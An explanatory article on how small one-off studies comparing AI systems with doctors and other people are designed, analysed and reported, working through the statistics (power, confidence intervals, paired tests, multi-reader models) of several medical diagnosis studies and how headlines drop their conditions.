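# Small one-off comparisons of humans and AI: what they show, and how they mislead deployment decisions and forecasts

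## What a one-off comparison measures

A one-off comparison is a single, unrepeated study that compares an AI system with people, or people using AI with people working without it, on one task or a narrow set of tasks. Many familiar claims about AI come from such studies, for instance that it diagnoses patients better than emergency doctors, or that it slows experienced programmers down by 19%. Most readers see only the headline number, the figure people quote without the study's conditions. That figure can be accurate and still mislead, because it describes the result of a particular test and readers apply it to "AI" and "doctors" in general.

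In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of a set of complex cases, and general physicians 36.1%. To arrive at those two percentages the researchers had to fix at least five things:

- The cases were 304 write-ups from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all of them hard to diagnose. On another set, 325 emergency admission records, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%, so the gap shrank from 47 points to about 34.
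- The people were generalists, and the 36.1% belongs to doctors who could consult reference materials.
- The configuration (the exact model version with its prompt, settings and tools) was a program that makes language models act out a panel of physicians. In a preprint of June 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the program scored 80% when it ran on OpenAI's o3 model and 85.5% when the researchers set it for maximum accuracy.
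- The scoring rule left the marking to an AI system, which compared each final diagnosis with the documented one. Another AI system supplied test results on request, and nobody examined a patient.
- The date is less obvious than it looks. The preprint had already reported results on 304 cases from the same journal sixteen months before *Science* did.

### Three designs

People quote results from three quite different designs as if they all answered the same question.

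In a study of AI alone against people alone, such as the Microsoft study, both sides work through the same cases separately and the researchers compare their scores. This shows which side does better on that test without the other's help, which bears on whether AI could take over the tested task.

A study that compares people with AI to people without it measures how access to the tool affects human performance. Such studies are usually randomised trials, in which people or tasks are randomly assigned to have AI or not. The 19% figure for programmers comes from a trial like this, so it describes programmers using certain tools and doesn't measure how well the AI performs by itself.

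Researchers can test AI against a fixed pass mark without any human participants. For example, they might give a model a medical licensing examination and check whether it passes. This still compares the model with people indirectly, because examiners set the pass mark for human candidates. Those candidates also have years of supervised practice, which the exam does not test and the model lacks.

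AI that outperforms people on its own may not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten written medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults. Some could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People consulting the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group without them did better. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their answer. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how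 they did with real users.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at asking for details the user has left out. People do sometimes perform better with a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial of 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients in written cases, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Researchers therefore have to measure separately each time whether a strong model improves its users' performance.

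### Terms for reading a result

A small trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), illustrates most of the vocabulary. Each of 50 American physicians received up to six vignettes, which are written cases prepared for testing. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources.

The sample is what the researchers tested to learn about a larger group. This trial has two samples. The 50 doctors stand in for doctors generally, and the six vignettes stand in for all the problems patients bring to a clinic. The doctors completed 244 cases, but these covered only six medical problems, and the model might have done better or worse on another six.

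Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. This interval is the range of true differences compatible with the data at the 95% level, so GPT-4 may have lowered these doctors' scores by up to four points or raised them by up to eight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, correctly concludes that the interval excludes a large benefit, leaves room for a modest one, and does not establish that the two ways of working are equivalent. The trial is therefore not enough to show that AI doesn't help doctors.

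Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Goh and colleagues planned for more than 80% power to detect a difference of 8 points. If the true gain were only 4 points, a trial with 80% power at 8 points would find it statistically significant only about 30% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what size of difference the study was likely to detect.

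The human baseline is the human performance an AI result is compared with, and it can change the headline result as much as the AI's performance can. The 2025 preprint of the Microsoft study put generalist physicians at 20% and called the system's accuracy four times higher. In the journal version, the doctors scored 36.1% and the system's score had hardly changed, so the ratio fell to about 2.3. The most likely reason for the difference in the doctors' scores is the reference materials, since *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) gives their scores in the *Science* study as a range from 22% to 36%.

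Researchers disagree on who should supply the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That baseline suits questions about general human ability, but it would be an odd choice for a diagnostic system, where the alternative is a doctor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on which humans the researchers sampled, which leads to contradictory headlines.

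Sometimes the people in a human baseline have help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build software agents, compares its AI system with two people per task, who could use an AI coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the AI system used. This is a sensible choice if people now work that way, but it compares AI with people using AI, which is not one of the three designs above. A reader who sees only the words "human baseline" would not know this.

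Elicitation is everything done to draw performance out of a model: the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and the number of attempts. Goh and colleagues also ran GPT-4 alone on their vignettes, using a prompt they had refined over several rounds, and it scored 92%. The physicians in the trial asked the chatbot their own questions. Better elicitation may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4's 92% and the 76% scored by physicians using it, but the trial did not test that explanation.

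External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, places and models. Even a perfectly run experiment can have very little of it. Clinicians had already summarised the vignettes in this trial, so it did not test interviewing a patient or deciding what to write down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as "informative about a specific configuration" and not as evidence about the effects of AI in general. This rule is stricter than the one most readers apply, but it seems about right for a field whose products change every few months.

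### Why there are so many of them

Expert time is expensive, and the cost grows with every person and every case. Goh and colleagues offered $100 to each resident and up to $200 to each senior physician for an hour's session. The total for all 50 was at most $7,600, not counting the physicians who marked every answer in pairs. Running the model three times over the same cases costs almost nothing by comparison. Researchers can therefore add AI results almost without limit, while the human sample stays small or is missing altogether. *AppSci-Bench* notes that tests of AI agents rarely include comparisons with anything other than AI.

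A quick, rough study is also often the only kind that can report on a current model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) observes that frontier laboratories release models every few weeks or months, while academic papers take about a year. A team that spends two years recruiting a thousand doctors will publish a precise estimate for a model that few people still use. Goh and colleagues collected all their data in a single month, and their paper still came out ten months later.

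Quick, rough studies are also good at finding large effects. If the 304 journal cases were a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the system's 83.2% would have a margin of error of about four points either way, and even a generous margin for the doctors would not close the 47-point gap. Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. That estimate is very imprecise, but in late 2023 it was useful to know that the difference was probably above zero. A small comparison can justify a bigger trial or show that a confident claim about what AI can't do is wrong.

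The remaining reason is that one clear figure is easy to repeat. A headline has room for "four times as accurate" but not for an interval from 2 to 30.

### From result to headline

The 2025 version of the Microsoft result shows how later accounts can leave out a comparison's conditions. The preprint's abstract names the model, describes the cases as diagnostically challenging ones from one journal, and calls the doctors generalists. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), gave the figure for the maximum-accuracy setting, "up to 85%", and described it as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The doctors were both experienced and generalist, but the two words give different impressions of how strong the comparison group was. The headline of Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*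 (2025), in *Fortune*, ends "four times more accurately than doctors", without describing the doctors. Readers had to read the body of a report, such as Euronews (2025), to learn that there were 21 doctors.

Headlines about the journal version in 2026 differed in whether they included the limits of the comparison. ICT&health kept the word "simulated" in its headline. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ends its headline with "Than Real Doctors" and mentions the simulation in the line below. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), for Fox Business, has "generalist" in the headline, but its browser-tab title leaves the word out and reads "twice as well as doctors".

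Much of the detail about what was tested is lost before any journalist is involved. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of papers that test language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test. Their example, an invented composite, follows an unfavourable result. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. They conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both reasonably concludes that the technology cannot do it. Nobody has lied, but the abstract and the newspaper leave out what the researchers tested.

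Older research on medical news found the same sequence. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 70 trials from abstract to press release and, where there was coverage, to the news. It looked for "spin", meaning reporting that plays up the benefit of a treatment. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for trials whose abstracts had spin in the conclusion, and in 7 of the other 42. Readers who saw only the press release overrated the treatment in 46% of trials with fewer than 112 participants, compared with 9% of larger trials.

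Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 university press releases with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release drew a stronger causal claim from a correlation than the paper had, 81% of news stories did the same, compared with 18% when the release kept to the paper. The study also found little sign that exaggeration increased coverage or that caveats reduced it. If that holds for AI research, researchers and press offices could keep the name of the model and the number of doctors in the first paragraph with very little loss of coverage. Some improvement seems possible, because Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report a later fall in one of the faults measured in 2014.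 Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that a more careful release would have produced a more careful story.

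## How much a small sample can show

In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison of an OpenAI model with two doctors on the written records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases. The medical news service epocrates reports the doctors' scores as 55.3% and 50.0%. These percentages correspond to 51 patients for the model, 42 for the better doctor and 38 for the other. The model beat the better doctor by nine patients, and each patient accounts for 1.3 percentage points.

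A different set of 76 patients would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample. For a proportion p from n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 5.4 points for the model's 67.1%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's score on patients like these could plausibly be from 56% to 78%.

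The gap between two scores is less certain than either score, because both of them vary. If the model and the doctor had seen separate groups of 76 patients, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.671 × 0.329/76 + 0.553 × 0.447/76) = 0.0785, or 7.85 points.

The interval for the 11.8-point lead then runs from about −4 to +27, so the model might be slightly worse than this doctor or much better. Its lead over the other doctor is 17.1 points, with an interval from about 2 to 33.

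These formulas are approximations that work best in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples. For the model's 67.1%, the Wilson interval is 56% to 77%, so the choice of interval makes little difference here, though it makes a large difference for scores close to 0% or 100%.

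How many patients would be enough? Suppose the true gap really is 11.8 points. To have 80% power, a study needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.671 × 0.329 + 0.553 × 0.447)/0.118² ≈ 264

patients on each side. With 76 on each side the power is only about a third. The gap enters the formula squared, so small gaps are very expensive: telling 60% from 55% takes roughly 1,530 patients per side. Anyone planning a follow-up should think about the smaller number too. The 11.8 is itself an uncertain estimate, and Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against calculating a study's power from the effect it happened to observe.

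### Testing both sides on the same cases

Because the model and the doctors saw the same patients, a small sample can show more. Both tend to fail on patients who are hard to diagnose, so comparing them patient by patient cancels out the effect of difficulty. A standard method for this is McNemar's test, which excludes every case that both got right or both got wrong and checks whether the remaining cases favour one side more than would be expected by chance.

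The gain from testing the model and the doctor on the same patients depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. If their successes were independent, this would happen in about 48% of patients. If it happens in only a quarter, the number of patients needed for 80% power falls to about 138, with both tested on all 138.

The totals of 51 right for the model and 42 for the doctor are consistent with different amounts of disagreement between them. If they disagreed on 19 of the actual 76 patients, a quarter of them, the model alone would have been right on 14 and the doctor alone on 5. The interval for the gap would then run from about 1 to 23 points, but an exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference.) If they disagreed on 31 patients,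 the model alone would have been right on 20 and the doctor alone on 11, and the interval would run from about −2 to +26 points.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered 79 patients, and there too the model got nine more right than the better doctor. Its methods describe no significance test for the emergency patients. Readers could have done one themselves if the paper had reported how many patients only the model got right and how many only the doctor did.

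A comparison of two OpenAI models in the same preprint suggests that a quarter is a plausible rate of disagreement. On 70 published cases, the newer model scored 88.6% and the older one 72.9%, with a p-value of 0.015 from McNemar's test. That p-value is consistent with 17 disagreements (24% of the cases), 14 favouring the newer model and 3 the older. But two models from one company are probably more alike than a model and a doctor, who may disagree more often, so a study comparing them may need more than 138 patients.

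Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it requires no extra data, only analyzing the differences question by question. But readers of a published comparison often have only the two totals, not the question-level results they would need for this analysis.

### Cases and people are both samples

The calculations so far compare the model only with the better of the two doctors. Most readers want to know how it compares with doctors in general. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported the result as 67% "compared to 55% for physicians", but 55% is the better doctor's score alone.

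The simplest way to estimate the average doctor's score from a sample of two is to take their mean, 52.7%, and build an interval from the difference between their scores. The standard error is half that difference, about 2.65 points. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 12.7 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, because two scores give a very imprecise estimate of how much doctors vary. The interval is therefore about 53% plus or minus 34 points, or roughly 19% to 86%.

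The interval includes 19%, though nobody believes the average board-certified doctor would score that low on these patients. It is wider than it needs to be because it uses only the two doctors' averages and ignores the useful information in the 152 individual diagnoses behind them. For instance, two equally good doctors could easily score 5.3 points apart through luck with particular patients, so much of the variation may come from the cases rather than the doctors. But the interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the 76 patients, who were the same for both doctors, were unusually easy to diagnose. In that case both scores would be too high, but the doctors would differ no more than usual.

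Radiology researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because their studies usually have several readers interpret the same images. *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares nine radiologists with a program that detects breast cancer. With false alarms held to 20%, the radiologists correctly located 71% of the cancers on average and the program 59%. A simple t-test that treats only the radiologists as a sample gives a confidence interval of 8 to 16 points for the 12-point gap, with a p-value of 0.00015. When an analysis of the same data also treats the mammograms as a sample, the interval widens to 0.4 to 23 points and the p-value rises to 0.04, so what looked like very strong evidence of a difference becomes marginal.

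The second analysis uses a multi-reader model. The analyst subtracts the program's score from each radiologist's score on the same images, and the spread of those differences shows how much the radiologists vary. The analyst then leaves out one image at a time and recalculates every score to see how strongly the results depend on particular images and how closely the radiologists' scores move together. The model adds the uncertainty from the radiologists to the uncertainty from the images.

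A multi-reader analysis also helps when there are few readers. If most of the uncertainty comes from the cases, the multiplier falls back towards 2, because there are many cases to estimate that uncertainty from. So a multi-reader analysis of the emergency study would give a much narrower range than 19% to 86%. It could not show much about how widely doctors in general differ, since it would still include only two. If those two were unusually similar, its interval would be too narrow.

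For a comparison in which everyone handles the same cases, a simplified version of the variance (the square of the standard error) is

variance of the gap = C/n + P/m + I/(n × m)

where n is the number of cases and m the number of people. C measures how much the AI's advantage changes from case to case, P how much people differ in ability, and I how much particular people do unexpectedly well or badly on particular cases. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a longer formula that separates healthy from diseased cases. It advises researchers to estimate the terms first and then try out different numbers of cases and readers.

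The table does this with values that roughly fit the emergency study. It assumes that doctors' true scores have a standard deviation of 7 points (P = 0.0049) and sets C and I at 0.12 each, which corresponds to disagreement on about a quarter of patients. It uses the usual multiplier of 1.96, which makes the rows with two doctors look more precise than they are.

| Cases | Doctors | Margin of error for the gap between AI and the average doctor |
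|---|---|---|
| 76 | 2 | ±14 points |
| 760 | 2 | ±10 points |
| 76 | 20 | ±9 points |
| 760 | 20 | ±4 points |

Under these assumptions, using ten times as many doctors would improve the study more than using ten times as many patients. Neither change would help very much alone, because adding doctors doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few patients, and vice versa.

A large British mammography study had the opposite imbalance, comparing an AI system with 552 human readers on only 120 cases, according to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*. With that many readers, P/m is close to zero. But only 70 breasts in those cases had cancer, so the AI's 84% detection rate alone has a standard error of more than 4 points. Another 500 readers could not have settled whether the AI's true rate was below the human average of 90%. The diagnostic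 trial by Goh and colleagues had the same weakness, with 50 doctors but only six vignettes.

Software for these models is freely available. *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning* (McKinney, 2022) describes a library that compares an algorithm with a panel of readers and simulates the power of a planned study. Imaging researchers now use this approach. For example, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treats both readers and cases as random samples. Statistically, comparisons involving language models could do the same.

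### Why rerunning a model adds no cases

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers run them several times and average the scores. This is good practice, but it doesn't add patients to the sample. Ten runs on 76 patients produce 760 answers, and an analyst who treated those as independent cases would report a margin of error of about 3 points, when the true margin for a single run is closer to 11.

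Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Data noise comes from having tested these questions rather than another equally good set. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. In the formula above, running the model k times reveals a further term, R/(n × k), which shrinks as k grows, while C/n stays the same. Even a model that always gave the same answers would have data noise. Wang points out that a model that gets 52 of 100 questions right is not reliably better than one that gets 50, however consistent both are.

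In an invented example in Miller, two models answer the same 198 questions. If each model answers each question once, the smallest gap the test can detect with 80% power is about 13 points. With ten runs each, it is 7.5 points. By the same formula, an infinite number of runs would only reduce it to 6.6, so detecting a smaller gap with the same power requires more questions.

A doctor can't take the test ten times without remembering the earlier attempts. If the second model in that example were a person who answered once, running the first model ten times would reduce the detectable gap from 13 points to about 11, and more runs would hardly change it.

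Repeated runs make a small test much more informative for developers choosing between two similar models, but they do less for comparisons with people. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Variation between runs is only part of the uncertainty in a score, however, and Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for calculating confidence intervals from it alone.

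Even new questions may add less information than their number suggests if many are variants of the same problem. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems that researchers had generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

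The usual correction divides the number of problems by the design effect, 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where v is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. In these data ρ was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The correction is often smaller. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects carried about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

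Repeated diagnoses of the same patient are also not independent. In the emergency study, each doctor diagnosed 76 patients at one hospital from their records at three stages of care, making 228 diagnoses. Counting these as 228 independent cases would make the results look far more precise than they are.

### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

A weak study can miss a real difference, or find one and get its size badly wrong. Suppose the model's true lead over a doctor is 5 points and the standard error is 7.85, as in the unpaired calculation. The study then has about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed gap has to be at least 1.96 × 7.85 = 15.4 points to be significant, so every significant result will show a gap at least three times the true lead. Significant results would show an average gap of about 19 points, and about one in twenty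 of them would show the doctor ahead.

This can happen even if the researchers do nothing wrong, because the exaggeration comes from paying attention only to results that pass the threshold. If ten teams ran this study and only the one with a significant result published it, readers would see a lead of 15 points or more and have no way of knowing about the other nine studies. Statisticians call an exaggerated effect a Type M (magnitude) error and an effect in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

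Card and colleagues applied this argument to language research, reviewing 117 comparisons in which people rated AI-generated text, from 41 papers at a large 2019 conference. In 69% of the comparisons, researchers had used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. Simulations based on larger datasets showed that three raters and 100 items would usually be too few to detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Even in the most favourable conditions they tried, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

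The survey also tested whether smaller studies reported larger effects, a pattern expected if disappointing results went unpublished. They tended to, but only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. The survey is therefore good evidence that the studies were weak, but much poorer evidence of how much the published effects were exaggerated.

A reader who came across the emergency study because its result was striking should therefore expect a repeat to show a lead smaller than 11.8 points, though this doesn't prove that the original figure is too large.

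### "No significant difference", many outcomes and no failures

People often read "no significant difference" as "the same". In a preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, for example, an OpenAI model scored 20.2 points higher on six written cases than doctors using conventional resources, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9 and a p-value of 0.055. Brodeur and colleagues write that the model "performed comparably" to the doctors, and they use the same words for its comparison with GPT-4, where the estimated difference was 4.4 points. A 20-point lead that narrowly misses significance is mild evidence that the model is better, rather than evidence that the two are equal.

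To show that two sides are roughly equal, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If a model is exactly as accurate as a doctor and the two disagree on a quarter of cases, a study needs about 785 shared cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than 5 percentage points worse. In the British mammography study, the AI found 84% of cancers at the developer's recommended threshold and the readers found 90%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.34). AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* claims parity in its headline but reports the researchers' statement that the test sets were too small to show equivalence at that threshold.

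Testing many outcomes creates the opposite problem. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. The emergency study compared the model with two doctors at three stages, which makes six comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%, but the comparisons share patients, so the true figure is lower. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here means requiring a p-value below about 0.008.

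Such corrections can change a ranking. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring places on the leaderboard were not significant after correction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims and puts more weight on the size of an effect and its interval than on whether the result is significant. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more cases at the same power, which would raise the 264 patients per side to about 450. That seems too much to ask for a first look at a new model, but it's reasonable for a claim that a hospital will act on.

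A perfect record can also mislead. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in 76 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate of such mistakes were certain to be zero. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening with real models on a 20-question benchmark, where the confidence intervals shrank to a single point.

A small comparison can't show that a system is free of rare, serious errors, no matter how well the system does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the data at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 76 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.9%, or about one patient in 26. With 20 cases, it could be 14%. Bringing the limit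 down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

### When a few cases are enough

A small sample can detect a large difference. If a model is right 90% of the time and doctors 50%, about 20 cases on each side give 80% power.

Even a single case may be enough to show that a model can do something, though not how often it will. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, because the chance of doing so by luck is close to zero. When a model has solved a few of the problems in a test, the usual statistical rules apply to its score.

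Even a large gap is uncertain when it comes from a handful of cases. In another part of their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues gave a model five written cases about managing patients. It scored 49.0 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. The doctors gave 199 responses, so their average on these five cases is fairly precise. The statistical analysis accounted for some cases being harder than others, but not for the AI's advantage varying from case to case, so the interval is probably too narrow for patients unlike these five. If one counts only which side did better on each case, even winning all five gives a p-value of 0.06. The model was very probably much better on these cases, but five are too few to show how large its lead would be on others.

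## Written medical cases: AI alone against doctors

The five management cases come from one of six experiments in the *Science* study. Brodeur and colleagues, a team led from Harvard and Stanford, gave written material to OpenAI's reasoning models and compared the models' answers with those of doctors, older models or both. They used o1-preview, released in September 2024, for five of the experiments, and o1, released that December, for the one on emergency patients. The figures below are from the preprint.

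| Task | Cases | People compared | Model's result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for hard published cases | 143 | None | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | – |
| Explain the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, each in four stages | Senior and junior hospital doctors, from a 2024 study | Full marks on 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 80 (junior) |
| Choose the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | Doctors in a trial published in 2025 | Median 86% | Median 34% |
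| Diagnose vignettes | 6 | Doctors in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues | Median 97% | Median 74% |
| Estimate the probability of a disease | 5 (results for 4) | 553 clinicians, from a 2021 study | Smaller average error on 11 of 12 estimates | Smaller on 1 of 12 |
| Diagnose emergency patients at triage | 79 | Two internists, tested for this study | 65.8% | 54.4% and 48.1% |

Only the emergency experiment, which used real patients' cases, tested new doctors, and there were two of them. The other human scores came from earlier studies that had used the same cases. This made it easy to compare the model with many people, but the new graders had only the model's answers to mark, so they must have known the answers were the model's. The "baseline of hundreds of physicians" in the abstract consists mostly of the 553 clinicians in the probability study, 61 of whom were nurse practitioners or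 physician assistants.

In the probability experiment, the clinicians and the model estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Brodeur and colleagues compared the estimates with ranges from the medical literature. Both usually guessed too high. For pneumonia before any test, the range was 25% to 42%, the model's median estimate was 70% and the clinicians' was 80%. For heart disease after a positive stress test, the model's median of 10.9% fell within the range of 2% to 11%, while the clinicians' median was 70%. But for a urinary infection after a positive test, the model was further off than the clinicians, estimating 90% when the literature supports at most 8.3%.

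Brodeur and colleagues claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but their own figures don't support a claim that strong. In 18 of the teaching cases, they counted the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and the model did not list significantly more of them than the doctors had. Its lead on the six diagnostic vignettes was not statistically significant either. The journal version is more careful. Its title drops the word "Superhuman", and epocrates quotes its statement that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", which allows for exceptions.

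### The emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients from two weeks of emergency cases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but could not retrieve the data for one of them. All the patients were admitted to a general medical ward or to intensive care, so the scores may not apply to patients whom the emergency department treats and sends home.

The model and the two doctors read the same text from the hospital's records at three stages: after a nurse had triaged the patient, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission. At each stage, they listed possible diagnoses. Two other internists, who both co-wrote the study, had read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the true diagnosis. They then scored the lists, cut to five entries each, from 0 to 5. A 4 or 5 counted as a success and meant the list contained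 the diagnosis or something very close to it.

The model's 67.1% in the journal version could include cases where the right answer was fifth on its list, so its first guess may have been right less often than that. The difference can be large. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study by allenlimd, notes that on 101 of the published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right 66.3% of the time, while its first ten included the right one 81.2% of the time.

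The graders did not know who had written which list. Doctors and models write differently, so the researchers used software to spell out abbreviations and reduce every answer to a plain ranked list. An emergency doctor checked 100 of the converted lists and found one error. When the graders tried to guess the source, each answered "can't tell" for about five lists in six. One grader identified 14.8% correctly and the other 2.7%. If those are shares of all the lists, the first grader's guesses were usually right and the second's usually wrong. The blinding was good but not perfect, and none of the comparisons with reused scores had anything like it.

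The model's lead was largest at triage. By admission, according to allenlimd, the model scored 81.6% and the doctors 78.9% and 69.7%, so its lead over the better doctor had shrunk from nine patients to two. allenlimd concludes that AI has an edge when information is sparse and loses it as information accumulates. Another possible explanation is that the later records contained other doctors' opinions. The text included the emergency doctor's notes on medical decision-making at the second stage, and the admitting team's assessment and plan at the third. Reading these would bring everyone's scores closer together. If that is what happened, the triage scores are the better comparison of diagnostic skill, though even the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis.

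The journal version includes three fewer patients than the preprint, which barely changes the results. At triage, the model and the better doctor each have one fewer success and the other doctor has the same number as before, so the model's lead is still too small to rule out chance.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study doesn't analyze which patients the model gets wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people, for example, or people who don't speak English. It would be hard to find out from this sample, since the model failed on only 25 patients at triage.

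### Six vignettes and five management cases

The six diagnostic vignettes come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Researchers have never released them publicly, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors without AI scored 74% on the vignettes, and GPT-4 alone scored 92% over three runs. Brodeur and colleagues later gave each vignette to o1-preview once, and it scored 97%.

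The doctors scored 74% and o1-preview scored 97%, but the preprint's statistical analysis put the lead at 20.2 points, just short of significance. GPT-4's lead over the same doctors was smaller, at 16 points, yet it was significant, probably in part because GPT-4 was run on the test three times and o1-preview only once. The analysis treats each AI model as one more participant, so having only one run makes o1-preview's score less certain.

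The scale also left very little room for a model to show a significant lead over doctors. Doctors scored about 74%, so even a perfect model could lead by only about 26 points, and at this level of precision a lead had to reach almost 21 points to be significant. For the same reason, the six vignettes can hardly distinguish one strong model from another. The interval for o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 ran from −19.0 to 27.7 points.

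The interval for the management cases is nearly as wide, at about 35 points compared with 41 for the doctors' vignettes. It lies far above zero because the model led by 49 points. Such a large lead was possible because doctors using conventional resources had a median score of only 34%.

allenlimd blames the doctors' low scores on the marking scheme. One question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points spread over 22 items, and answers lose no points for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. A doctor who names only the few tests that matter most will therefore miss most of the points, which a model will get by listing everything.

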